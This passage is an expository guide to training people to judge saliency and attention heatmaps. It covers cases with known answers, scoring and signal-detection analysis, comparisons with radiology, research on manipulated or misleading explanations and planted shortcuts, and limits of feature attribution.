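A course meant to reduce false claims about models has to test readers on claims. Each exercise should pair a map with a written claim, because a pattern is an artifact only relative to a claim. For example, a heatmap that highlights a marker the model uses supports the claim "the output is sensitive to the marker", but not the mechanism claim "the model recognises the marker by its bright edges". Teachers can show the same map with both claims. They should score mechanism claims separately, because Xuan and colleagues found that understanding what an explanation shows did not help people see what it leaves out.

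### Cases with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary trained network does, so teachers have to build cases whose answers they know.

| Case | What the teacher knows | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | The map cannot show anything the network learned | Use the same image and architecture |
| Map computed from the image alone | The map contains no information about any model | Give it the same colours as the other maps |
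| Planted shortcut | Where the feature the model uses is | Confirm that the model uses it |
| Decoy marker, added at random to all classes | The marker does not help the model | Confirm that removing it leaves the output unchanged |
| Image transformer with and without registers | Bright background patches do not depend on what the patches show | Use pairs that differ in as little else as possible |

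Sarpong and Commey describe a similar procedure for planting shortcuts in text models. Researchers insert chosen words into the training data, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether a saliency method ranks them near the top. The main limitation is that the planted shortcut has to resemble the fault people are worried about.

Kirscher suggests variations on the corner marker, including a smaller square, a stripe along the border and simulated text. Readers who see only white squares may learn that a highlighted white square is always real, and both the variations and decoys guard against this habit.

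The released DINOv2 models with and without registers are a convenient pair, but they were trained separately and may differ in more than the registers. Jiang and colleagues' method gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the learned weights unchanged.

### Why the course needs sound maps

If every practice map is an artifact, a learner can get full marks by always answering "artifact" without looking at the maps, and the feedback rewards this.

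van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, measured how the mix of practice images affects readers. They randomly assigned 103 medical students to practise on 20 chest X-rays, of which either 30 or 70 per cent were normal. Each student also watched a 23-minute lecture, before or after practising. All of them then took the same test.

| Practice images | Order | Abnormal images recognised | Normal images recognised |
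|---|---|---|---|
| 30% normal | Practice first | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| 70% normal | Practice first | 89.1% | 65.2% |
| 30% normal | Lecture first | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| 70% normal | Lecture first | 89.6% | 72.8% |

Students who had practised mostly on abnormal images missed less disease but called many more healthy lungs abnormal. All four groups named the correct disease about half the time, so the share of abnormal images in practice seems mainly to have changed how readily students called an image abnormal.

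Training against misinformation has run into the same problem. Researchers disagree about whether games that teach people to spot fake news improve their judgement or make them doubt all news, as *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* found no evidence that one such game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. Feedback may help. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, adding feedback exercises to two games improved players' judgement, mainly because they recognised more of the real news.

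Researchers have not agreed on what proportion of cases should be sound. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (2016), Boutis, Cano and colleagues cite earlier work that put the best mix at 50 to 70 per cent abnormal, but argue that beginners may need more normal images. Half sound maps and half artifacts is a reasonable starting point for a heatmap course.

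The course should include some sound maps that look wrong. Boutis and colleagues asked trainees and doctors to classify 234 X-rays of children's ankles, and some of the normal ones were among the hardest. Normal ankles were harder to classify if they had a secondary ossification centre, a separate area of growing bone. The equivalent in a heatmap course is a map that looks strange but is correct, such as one that highlights a chest drain the model really uses.

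### Instruction, practice and feedback

Teachers should probably explain the artifacts before readers practise. In van Geel and colleagues' trial, students who watched the lecture before practising recognised more normal images and took less time per image in the test. The practice cases should then present the artifact types in random order. According to *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, mixing types of abnormal X-ray improves performance more than grouping them.

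Feedback works best when it shows readers what they got wrong. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, people who made a mistake saw the same X-ray again with arrows pointing to the fracture, if there was one. Arrows are less useful on a heatmap because an artifact and a real finding can look identical. Readers should instead see the result of the check used to tell them apart, such as the map from a network with random weights beside the original.

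Readers will probably still have room to improve after a short course. *How much practice is enough* followed paediatric trainees through the same kind of ankle X-rays, and their learning curves were still rising slowly after 234 cases.

### Three possible answers

Readers should be able to answer "artifact", "supports the claim" or "cannot tell without a check". For many maps, the third answer is the only one that can be justified from the picture alone. Readers who give it should also choose a check, so that it doesn't become a way to avoid deciding.

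A simple scoring scheme can reward this:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | −1 |
| "Cannot tell", with a check that would settle the case | 0.5 |
| "Cannot tell", with a check that would not | 0 |

A reader who gives a verdict with probability p of being right scores an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points. This is less than the 0.5 points for asking for the right check when p is below 0.75, so readers who know the right check should ask for it whenever they are less than 75 per cent sure of their verdict. Raising that reward to 0.8 would move the threshold to 90 per cent, which may suit medical uses.

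Error rates depend on how undecided answers are scored. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, examined a test in which fingerprint examiners could answer "inconclusive". For pairs of prints from the same finger, the error rate was 7.5 per cent if inconclusive answers counted as correct, 14.2 per cent if they were left out, and 55 per cent if they counted as errors.

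Luby and Kadane suggest looking at who gives these answers and to which items:

Share due to readers = variance between readers / (variance between readers + variance between items)

Suppose eight people judge four items and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. If two people answered "inconclusive" every time and nobody else did, the share attributable to readers is 1. If all eight gave that answer to the same item and to no other, the share is 0, because the item is the cause. In a heatmap course, a reader who answers "cannot tell" for every map needs help, while a map that nobody can judge by eye is a good example for teaching a check.

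Teachers can avoid much of the difficulty by asking readers who answer "cannot tell" which verdict seems more likely. Every reader then gives one of two verdicts on each map. Teachers can use these verdicts to measure how well readers recognise artifacts, and keep the points for choosing checks separate.

### Telling skill from suspicion

In this invented example, a reader judges 200 maps before a course and 200 comparable maps after it. Each set contains 60 artifacts and 140 sound maps. Sensitivity is the share of artifacts the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound maps the reader flags.

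| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts flagged | 30 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Sound maps flagged | 21 of 140 | 42 of 140 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 53% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 74.5% | 73% |

The reader catches many more artifacts but is wrong slightly more often overall. The course may have improved the reader's skill, made the reader more suspicious, or both.

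Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each map gives the reader an impression of how much it looks like an artifact, and that the reader flags every map above some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for sound maps and one for artifacts. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures skill regardless of where the reader sets the threshold.

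d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the value on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the area lies to the left of 0.

Before: d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.15) = 0 + 1.036 = 1.04

After: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37

The reader's skill improved. The reader also became more suspicious, as the threshold for flagging a map fell from 1.04 to 0.52 standard deviations above the average artifact-free map.

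The formula also shows how much each change contributed. With the old skill and the new threshold, z(sensitivity) would be 1.036 − 0.524 = 0.512, or a sensitivity of 70 per cent. The new threshold alone would therefore have raised sensitivity from 50 to 70 per cent, and better skill added the last 10 points. With the new skill and the old threshold, sensitivity would be 63 per cent and false alarms would stay at 15 per cent. About 64 per cent of flags would then be right, more than before the course, so this reader next needs practice with sound maps.

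The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common artifacts are. If 20 of the 200 maps were artifacts, the trained reader would flag 16 of those 20 but also 54 of the 180 sound maps, so only 23 per cent of flags would be correct. Sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and d′ would stay the same if the reader kept the same threshold.

One reader's results are not enough to judge a course. If the two tests are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement of 0.33 runs from about −0.26 to 0.92. Even if all readers were equally skilled, a course would need about seven readers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement this large.

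### Before, after and much later

The tests before and after the course need different maps, whereas *Evaluation of a short training course of chest X-ray interpretation* used the same 20 X-rays twice. Half the readers should take set A first and half set B, and an untrained group should take both to show the effect of practice. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the instructions, a four-map qualification test and 60 maps took about an hour. At that pace a 200-map test would take over three hours, so it is best spread over several sessions.

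Teachers should leave one method and one architecture out of the lessons and save them for the test. For example, a course could teach guided backpropagation on ResNet-50, then test readers on deconvnet and the transformer Swin. If d′ falls sharply for deconvnet, readers have probably learned what the outlines look like without understanding how altered backward rules produce them. Testing the new method and the new architecture separately shows which one readers struggle with. For attention maps, the misleading image patches in Gemma-4 would make a good final test.

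A delayed test shows whether readers keep the skill, but repeated testing can also help them keep it. *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which 106 medical trainees learned to read elbow X-rays. After a year, trainees who had judged 20 X-rays every two months showed no significant decline, with or without feedback. The scores of those who had taken no further tests had fallen by 8.1 per cent relative to the other groups. A course could therefore use short tests as refreshers, but to measure forgetting it needs some readers who don't take them.

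A final test can measure whether recognising artifacts better helps readers understand the model better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a forward-simulation experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's output. Some saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw a map computed only from the image. People who saw these uninformative maps predicted the output less accurately than people who saw no explanation. A good course should reduce that harm by teaching readers to recognise and ignore such maps.

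### Existing teaching material

Three publications from 2026 cover much of the content, but none is a complete reader course.

| Material | Audience | Useful content | What a course must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirscher's notebook | Master's and PhD students who know Python and deep learning | Code for five saliency methods, random networks and planted shortcuts, with exercises and expected results | Attention maps and a scored reading test |
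| *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* | Radiologists, with no programming needed | Plausibility and faithfulness, overtrust, and what to do when methods disagree | Practice cases with feedback |
| Sarpong and Commey's checklist | Authors and reviewers | Ten items to report, with two worked examples | Practice in judging maps |

The notebook is the best source of cases because students can change a marker or baseline and see what happens. But its exercises teach people to run checks, and a student could complete all of them without judging an unfamiliar map.

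The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives good advice for readers who can't run code. When two methods highlight very different regions, it warns against choosing the map that matches clinical intuition. It recommends looking at validation data, raising the discrepancy with the vendor and making an independent clinical judgement. This would make a useful exercise in which readers see two conflicting maps and choose what to do next.

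Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for authors to specify the question, the method and the evidence. It is not an agreed standard. Authors can easily overlook an item, as Sarpong and Commey do in their own image example. They report the blurred baseline, the 200 integration steps and several test results, but not whether the map shows signed or absolute values, which the checklist includes.

### When to automate a check

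Software should run any check that follows a fixed procedure and requires no judgement about the image. It can redraw maps on a shared scale, try a second baseline, shift the image by one pixel or compare the result with random networks. For attention maps, it can look for tokens or patches that stay bright across unrelated inputs. Once someone has written the code, these checks take little effort and do not depend on readers remembering them a year later.

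Checking also scores higher than judging by eye in the invented example, under the scoring scheme above. The trained reader gets 146 maps right and 54 wrong, for 92 points. A reader who asked for the right check on every map would get 100.

People still have to decide what claim a map is meant to support, whether a highlighted drain could be a shortcut, and what should replace a covered region. Training should focus on these decisions and on choosing checks. Readers also need to know what an automated result means. After a randomised control, for example, software should report "changed when weights were randomised" rather than "validated".

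### A short form to publish with a map

Readers can judge a published map only if they know how it was made and tested. The 2026 review for radiologists cites a survey of 179 radiology studies that used explanation methods. Only one of those studies formally measured the quality of its explanations.

The form below condenses Sarpong and Commey's checklist and extends it to attention maps. It adds lines for the claim and for how the authors chose the example, because they may have picked a striking map from hundreds. The entries on the right are invented.

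| Line | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the map is evidence for | The pneumonia score for this X-ray is sensitive to the scanner label |
| Model and output | Model version, and whether the output is a score or a probability | Classifier version 2, score |
| Method | For saliency maps, the method, layer, baseline and noise. For attention maps, the layers and heads, how they were combined, and any tokens removed | Integrated Gradients, blurred baseline, 200 steps |
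| Display | Signs, clipping, smoothing and colour scale | Signed, unclipped, same scale for all maps |
| Choice of example | How many maps the authors made, and why they chose this one | Median of 300 maps by share of colour on the label |
| Randomised control | What random networks produced | None of 20 random copies had as much colour on the label (p = 0.048) |
| Change and effect | What the authors changed in the input or network, and what happened to the output | Covering the label with grey or blurred pixels lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.4. Covering equal areas elsewhere lowered it by at most 0.3 |
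| Known artifacts | Which artifacts the method is prone to, and how the authors tested for them | Baseline effects: the label stayed bright with a grey baseline |
| Not shown | A tempting claim that the map does not support | How the network recognises the label |

Authors who skipped a check should write "not done", so that nobody mistakes an empty line for a pass.

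## Where the comparison with radiology fails

Radiologists can learn to recognise artifacts from a catalogue because they can use other evidence to find out what was in the body, they know what healthy anatomy looks like, and the physics of a scan is the same for every patient. Heatmap readers have much less of this, but they can run tests on a network that no doctor could run on a patient.

### Checking the answer

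In the cases of suspected aortic dissection, doctors eventually used surgery, a gated scan or an ultrasound probe to find out whether the line on the original scan was a tear. Pathologists can also examine tissue that surgeons remove, and engineers can scan test objects with known contents.

Nobody can look up a network's mechanism in this way. Every weight is available, but a list of millions of numbers doesn't show whether the network responds to nodules or to tubing. A reader who dismisses a pattern as an artifact may never learn whether they were right.

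However, a researcher can copy a network exactly, change one part and run both copies on the same image, while a doctor cannot scan a copy of the patient without the suspected tear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this puts the study of networks in a better position than other sciences. Besides replacing all the weights with random ones, it suggests replacing those of a single block, rotating the internal vectors at random, or using a partly trained copy. These last three controls test narrower questions, such as whether a finding depends on what one block has learned.

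Planted shortcuts can serve as test objects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on images to which they had added a marker for one class. They then added the marker to unmarked images that a classifier had not assigned to that class, and counted how many switched to it. They treated the classifier as relying on the marker if more than 85 per cent switched, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent did.

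Radiology's reference labels can also be uncertain. Software extracted the NIH chest X-ray labels from written reports. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from this collection and one other. Positive labels were correct less often than the documentation claimed, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. Better collections use the consensus of several radiologists, but those radiologists are still interpreting the same image.

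Researchers can test whether a network's output depends on a marker by adding and removing it, and the result can be clearer than what radiologists can learn from many patients. The difference from radiology is greatest for claims about mechanism, which this test can't settle.

### What the picture depicts

Even a badly blurred CT scan is a picture of a patient, and a line across the aorta either corresponds to a dissection flap or does not. A saliency map is the result of a formula, so if the software has calculated the gradient correctly, there is nothing else the map should match. Concluding from a large gradient in one region that the model detects nodules requires an argument, which a better picture can't supply. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this gap between the measured quantity and the claim as a type of failure separate from chance findings.

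Ordinary scans are also calculated. The ultrasound formula for depth, for example, estimates the position of a reflector in the body, but that position does not depend on the calculation.

Functional MRI is a closer comparison. Its software colours the voxels that pass a statistical test and lays the colours over an anatomical scan. A heatmap on an X-ray is built the same way. In both cases the anatomy underneath is real, which can make the coloured layer seem more credible.

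Brain activity maps and saliency maps also invite the same kind of inference. In neuroscience, reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is in a particular mental state. This is difficult because one region can take part in many functions. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks involve fear, and a region is active in 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. The region is then active in 16 tasks with fear and 32 without, so only a third of the tasks that activate it involve fear. Someone who sees colour on the lung in a saliency map and concludes that the model uses lung tissue likewise needs to know how often models that use lung tissue produce such a map, and how often other models do.

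*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an influential neuroscience study in which research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and reached different results. Psychologists and social scientists had similar trouble with false findings and responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests and analysis plans registered in advance. Researchers who study neural networks can adopt all three.

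### Agreement with radiologists

Radiologists often recognise a false structure because it doesn't fit normal anatomy. Heatmap readers have no such reference, because nobody knows in advance which regions a heatmap should highlight when a network classifies an image correctly. Readers tend to compare the map with where they would look themselves. Researchers have built the same comparison into benchmarks that score heatmaps by their overlap with radiologists' outlines.

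In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays this way. Their score equals 1 if every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it. They compared the methods with a mask made by averaging the outlines from other patients. This mask is the same for every X-ray and contains no information about the model.

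| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For both conditions, only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, significantly outperformed the average mask. But XRAI also failed the test with random weights. Its maps from a trained and a random network were more alike than its maps of two different X-rays. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients counterpart overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes with a random network than with a trained one. Overlap can therefore come from the image and the method rather than from anything the network learned.

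The randomisation results depend on the threshold for passing. Guided backpropagation failed the original test in 2018 but passed Arun and colleagues' version, which required only that the randomised map differ from the original more than maps of different patients usually differ from each other.

Recent benchmarks show similar results. Chapagai and colleagues found that the brightest point of the DenseNet classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 per cent of 520 findings, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists who marked a single point. A miss is hard to interpret because the method may have misrepresented a network that uses the lesion, or it may have correctly shown that the network uses something else.

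A map that highlights the same region as a radiologist is no easier to interpret than one that doesn't. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a collection of brain tumour scans in which earlier work had predicted the type of tumour from information outside the tumour. A network trained on these scans may use both the tumour and its surroundings, in which case a map that showed only the tumour would agree better with a radiologist but describe the network less accurately.

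Qiu measured how much of a good score reflects only where disease usually appears. He moved each box that the software had drawn from a heatmap, for example to the centre of the image, without changing its size. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position counted as correct every time, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Leaving out this condition reduced the average score of class activation mapping, a method closely related to Grad-CAM, from 0.490 to 0.417. Of the other seven conditions, the two methods beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four. Radiologists beat the boxes on four to seven, so the test was difficult but possible to pass.

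Qiu also built a method that multiplies a class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with other patients' X-rays. The combined maps overlapped better with radiologists' boxes under a strict criterion, but they agreed least, of the three methods he compared, with an occlusion test of what affected the classifier's output. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels, so it can improve the location without showing what the classifier used. The gain in overlap is less certain than the loss in faithfulness, because Qiu made his design choices on the same boxes he used for scoring.

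Agreement with radiologists still has some value. The chest X-ray classifiers in *Attention Without Grounding* passed its patch-covering test, and their maps overlapped more with the correct boxes than with shifted or randomly placed ones. Together, these results are much better evidence than overlap alone. Heatmap readers can also partly make up for the lack of a normal anatomy to learn from by studying many maps from random networks. These maps show what a method tends to produce by itself, but not what a sound network's map should look like.

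### Altered maps that look ordinary

An artifact entry includes an appearance, but a misleading map can look exactly like a good one. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the change, and made the heatmaps match patterns of their own choosing. For an image x and a target pattern, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

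‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" describes how to alter an image so that its heatmap resembles a chosen target while the model's output stays the same. The method minimises a loss with two terms, one for the difference between the heatmap and the target and one for the change in output, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, a photograph of a dog produces the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap is a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated. The paper reports tests on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and the predicted class never changed.

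The function used earlier to explain speckle, f(x₁, x₂) = 0.02 sin(100x₁) + x₂, shows how this is possible.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.0157 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Neither input changes by more than 0.02 and the output stays at 0.50, but the brightest pixel on the gradient map switches from x₁ to x₂. The surface on which the output is constant bends sharply, so a small change in the inputs can greatly change the gradient's direction.

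Reducing the bend makes maps harder to manipulate. When Dombrowski and colleagues calculated the map, they replaced each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β gives a rounder curve. The paper proves that moving a distance d along the surface of constant output changes the direction of the gradient by at most βCd, where C depends on the network's weights. In its experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps from the altered images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed map, but with less success.

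Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, did the same with chest X-rays. They shifted the heatmaps' colour towards a square in the top right corner while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other small changes reduced that accuracy to 0.01, so nearly all the rankings were reversed, while the heatmaps stayed similar to the originals.

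A commercial prototype was vulnerable too. The researchers had no access to its internals, so they designed the image changes using their own networks. The altered images lowered its accuracy score by 8.6 per cent but hardly changed its heatmaps.

The experiment also tested whether two radiologists could spot the alterations after training. They studied 150 labelled pairs of original and altered X-rays, then tried to pick the altered image from each of 270 new pairs. Guessing would get about 135 right. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging got 121 right (44.8 per cent), and the one with two years got 63 (23.3 per cent).

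Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience may help, but two readers are too few to establish this, and neither did better than chance. The lower score is too low to be explained by guessing. That reader must have left some pairs unanswered or consistently preferred the wrong image, but the published description does not make clear which. The 150 labelled examples were not enough to bring either reader above chance, and without a test before the training, the study can't show whether they helped.

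Such alterations are unlikely to arise by accident, since someone has to search for them. A hospital that controls its own images may therefore have little reason to worry about them. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone could also retrain the model to produce misleading maps, so a hospital that buys a model can't rule out manipulation by protecting its images. Covering the highlighted region and measuring the model's output is a better safeguard than studying the map, because it doesn't depend on how the map was calculated.

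### Shortcuts nobody suspected

A heatmap can also fail without manipulation, when the model relies on something nobody thought to look for. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when a person already suspected them and looked at the right images. All the methods did poorly on the blur, which has no edges or distinct shape to highlight.

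Maps can also indicate a problem that does not exist. The table scores how closely the maps of tagged hand X-rays match an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

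The maps resembled the ideal map more when the model used the tag, but the difference was modest. Large blank areas in both pictures may have raised all the scores, so the gap between the rows is more informative than the scores.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

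| Explanation shown | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps were less keen on the faulty model than on the sound one, but their median answer about the faulty model was neutral. A warning did not change the median for either model. The only group to reject the faulty model had both a warning and a concept test. This test measures how strongly the output depends on a feature that the user names, so someone first has to suspect the right feature.

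*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and suggests that some methods may help detect unknown shortcuts. A difference between two models' explanations is easier to notice than a fault in one model's explanations, but a hospital with a single finished product has no shortcut-free model to compare it with.

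Radiologists also overlook unfamiliar patterns. Rib reverberation, for example, was visible in a published scan before anyone described it. In both fields, people can look for faults by other means. Chapagai and colleagues found that at Stanford Hospital their DenseNet classifier flagged only 0.8 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4 per cent at the hospital where it was trained. It still ranked those patients well, so the main problem was the threshold for raising a flag. Checking predictions against local diagnoses revealed this fault, which the heatmaps could not have shown.

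### Several explanations for the same evidence

A map may fail to answer the reader's question even if it contains no artifact, nobody has tampered with it, and the model has no hidden shortcut. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

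These methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness makes the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Under linearity, if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

With a single input x, completeness alone determines the score. The table shows four functions at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, so each score is f(1) − f(0).

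| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Score for x | If x rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − 2x | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

The first three functions receive the same score although they respond to a small change in three different ways. The last receives a score of zero although it responds most strongly. A reader who knows only the score can't tell whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

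Linearity lets the same construction work for one feature among many. The theorem concerns any rule that uses these scores to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. If sensitivity is the chance of catching a falling model and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a rising one, both in the worst case, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule for reading the map that guarantees a sensitivity of 80 per cent can guarantee a specificity of at most 20 per cent. A reader who ignored the map and answered "falling" at random 80 per cent of the time would do as well.

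The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood the reader is asking about, and that the family of models is flexible enough to contain functions like those in the table. Neural networks normally meet both conditions. Linear models do not, and these methods give the right answer for them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, because their theorem describes the worst case and training may rarely produce such awkward functions. They trained ten networks on each of several datasets, then used attribution methods to predict whether raising one feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. On three image datasets, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to nearby inputs, were all close to guessing. On tables of measurements, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME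 sometimes did much better.

These experiments changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10 per cent of its range. They show that a pixel's score is weak evidence about what would happen if that pixel changed. Heatmaps may still be useful for questions about whole regions, which these experiments didn't test and which people who read heatmaps usually ask.

The remedy is to ask the question directly by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature. If n random changes of up to δ are tried, the chance of detecting an effect that reaches ε somewhere in that range is

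1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the chance of success in five tries is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. For ten pixels that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 tries, because the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Covering a whole region at once takes far fewer tries, but it shows only the effect of that particular cover.

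*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another proof, checked by computer, that no ranking of features that occur together can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking decides between every pair. Suppose a scanner label and a bed rail always appear in the same X-rays. One training run may produce a network that relies more on the label, and another a network that relies more on the rail. A faithful ranking must put the label first for one network and the rail first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. Completeness rules out a tie, which would otherwise resolve the conflict. A reader who cares about only one network can give up stability, but should not expect the ranking to hold after the developer retrains the network.

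Looking inside the network does not remove the problem. Units A and B in the example both copy the input, so "A carries the answer" and "B carries the answer" fit equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because swapping the two units leaves the network the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of small networks in which many incompatible explanations remained even after the researchers selected for accuracy and simplicity. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one a method returns.

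An unclear scan may show a torn aorta or only an artifact of the aorta's motion. Further imaging can usually settle which, because the aorta is either torn or not. Further tests on a network, such as switching off two units at once, can also rule out explanations. But they may show that the network has two working routes to the same output, in which case there is no single answer to which one it uses.

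### Artifacts that change with the model

Sound and magnetism behave the same way in every hospital, so a reference entry on reverberation stays useful for decades. Heatmap artifacts depend on networks that people constantly redesign and retrain, so entries on these artifacts may become outdated sooner. High-norm tokens, for instance, carry different information in different image transformers.

Even retraining the same design can change the saliency map. Arun and colleagues trained two copies of the classifier InceptionV3 to detect a collapsed lung, starting from different random weights, and compared their maps of the same X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. XRAI was also the most consistent method between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, at 0.487. Two networks trained directly on radiologists' outlines scored 0.976.

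Two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, so their maps can differ without either being wrong. The low scores still make it hard to teach what a normal map looks like, because normal would have to be defined separately for each trained network.

Chapagai and colleagues found that the meaning of a plausible map can change between hospitals even when the network stays the same. They kept only the half of the DenseNet classifier's positive flags whose maps had the most colour on the chest. At the training hospital, the share of false flags rose slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent. In Vietnam, it fell from 56.6 to 50.3 per cent. Someone who had learned to distrust such maps at the training hospital would have been misled in Vietnam. Keeping the half with the highest confidence instead reduced the share in Vietnam further, to 42.1 per cent. Both of their classifiers had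 passed a randomised control, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned.

Some entries in a catalogue of artifacts should stay valid longer than others. The blank regions in Integrated Gradients come from the formula itself, so they appear with any network. Clipping and separate colour scales also have the same effect on every map. Catalogues can treat entries for these artifacts as permanent. Entries for artifacts that depend on the architecture need to list the models in which researchers have observed them, and someone has to check for these artifacts again in each new model.

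### When software invents the anatomy

Radiology is beginning to face the same difficulties. A fully sampled MRI scan can take several hours, so hospitals spend minutes collecting part of the data and use software to fill in the rest. Trained networks now do some of this work. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and Soni, 2026), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, warns that such networks sometimes add false structures or remove real ones. It calls these errors hallucinations and says that they are hard to see and that readers may mistake them for anatomy.

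*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces a brain scan in which a network added a groove to the brain's surface and a knee scan in which a network removed the signs of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage. It also develops an attack that causes such errors by making small changes to the input, much as Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated heatmaps.

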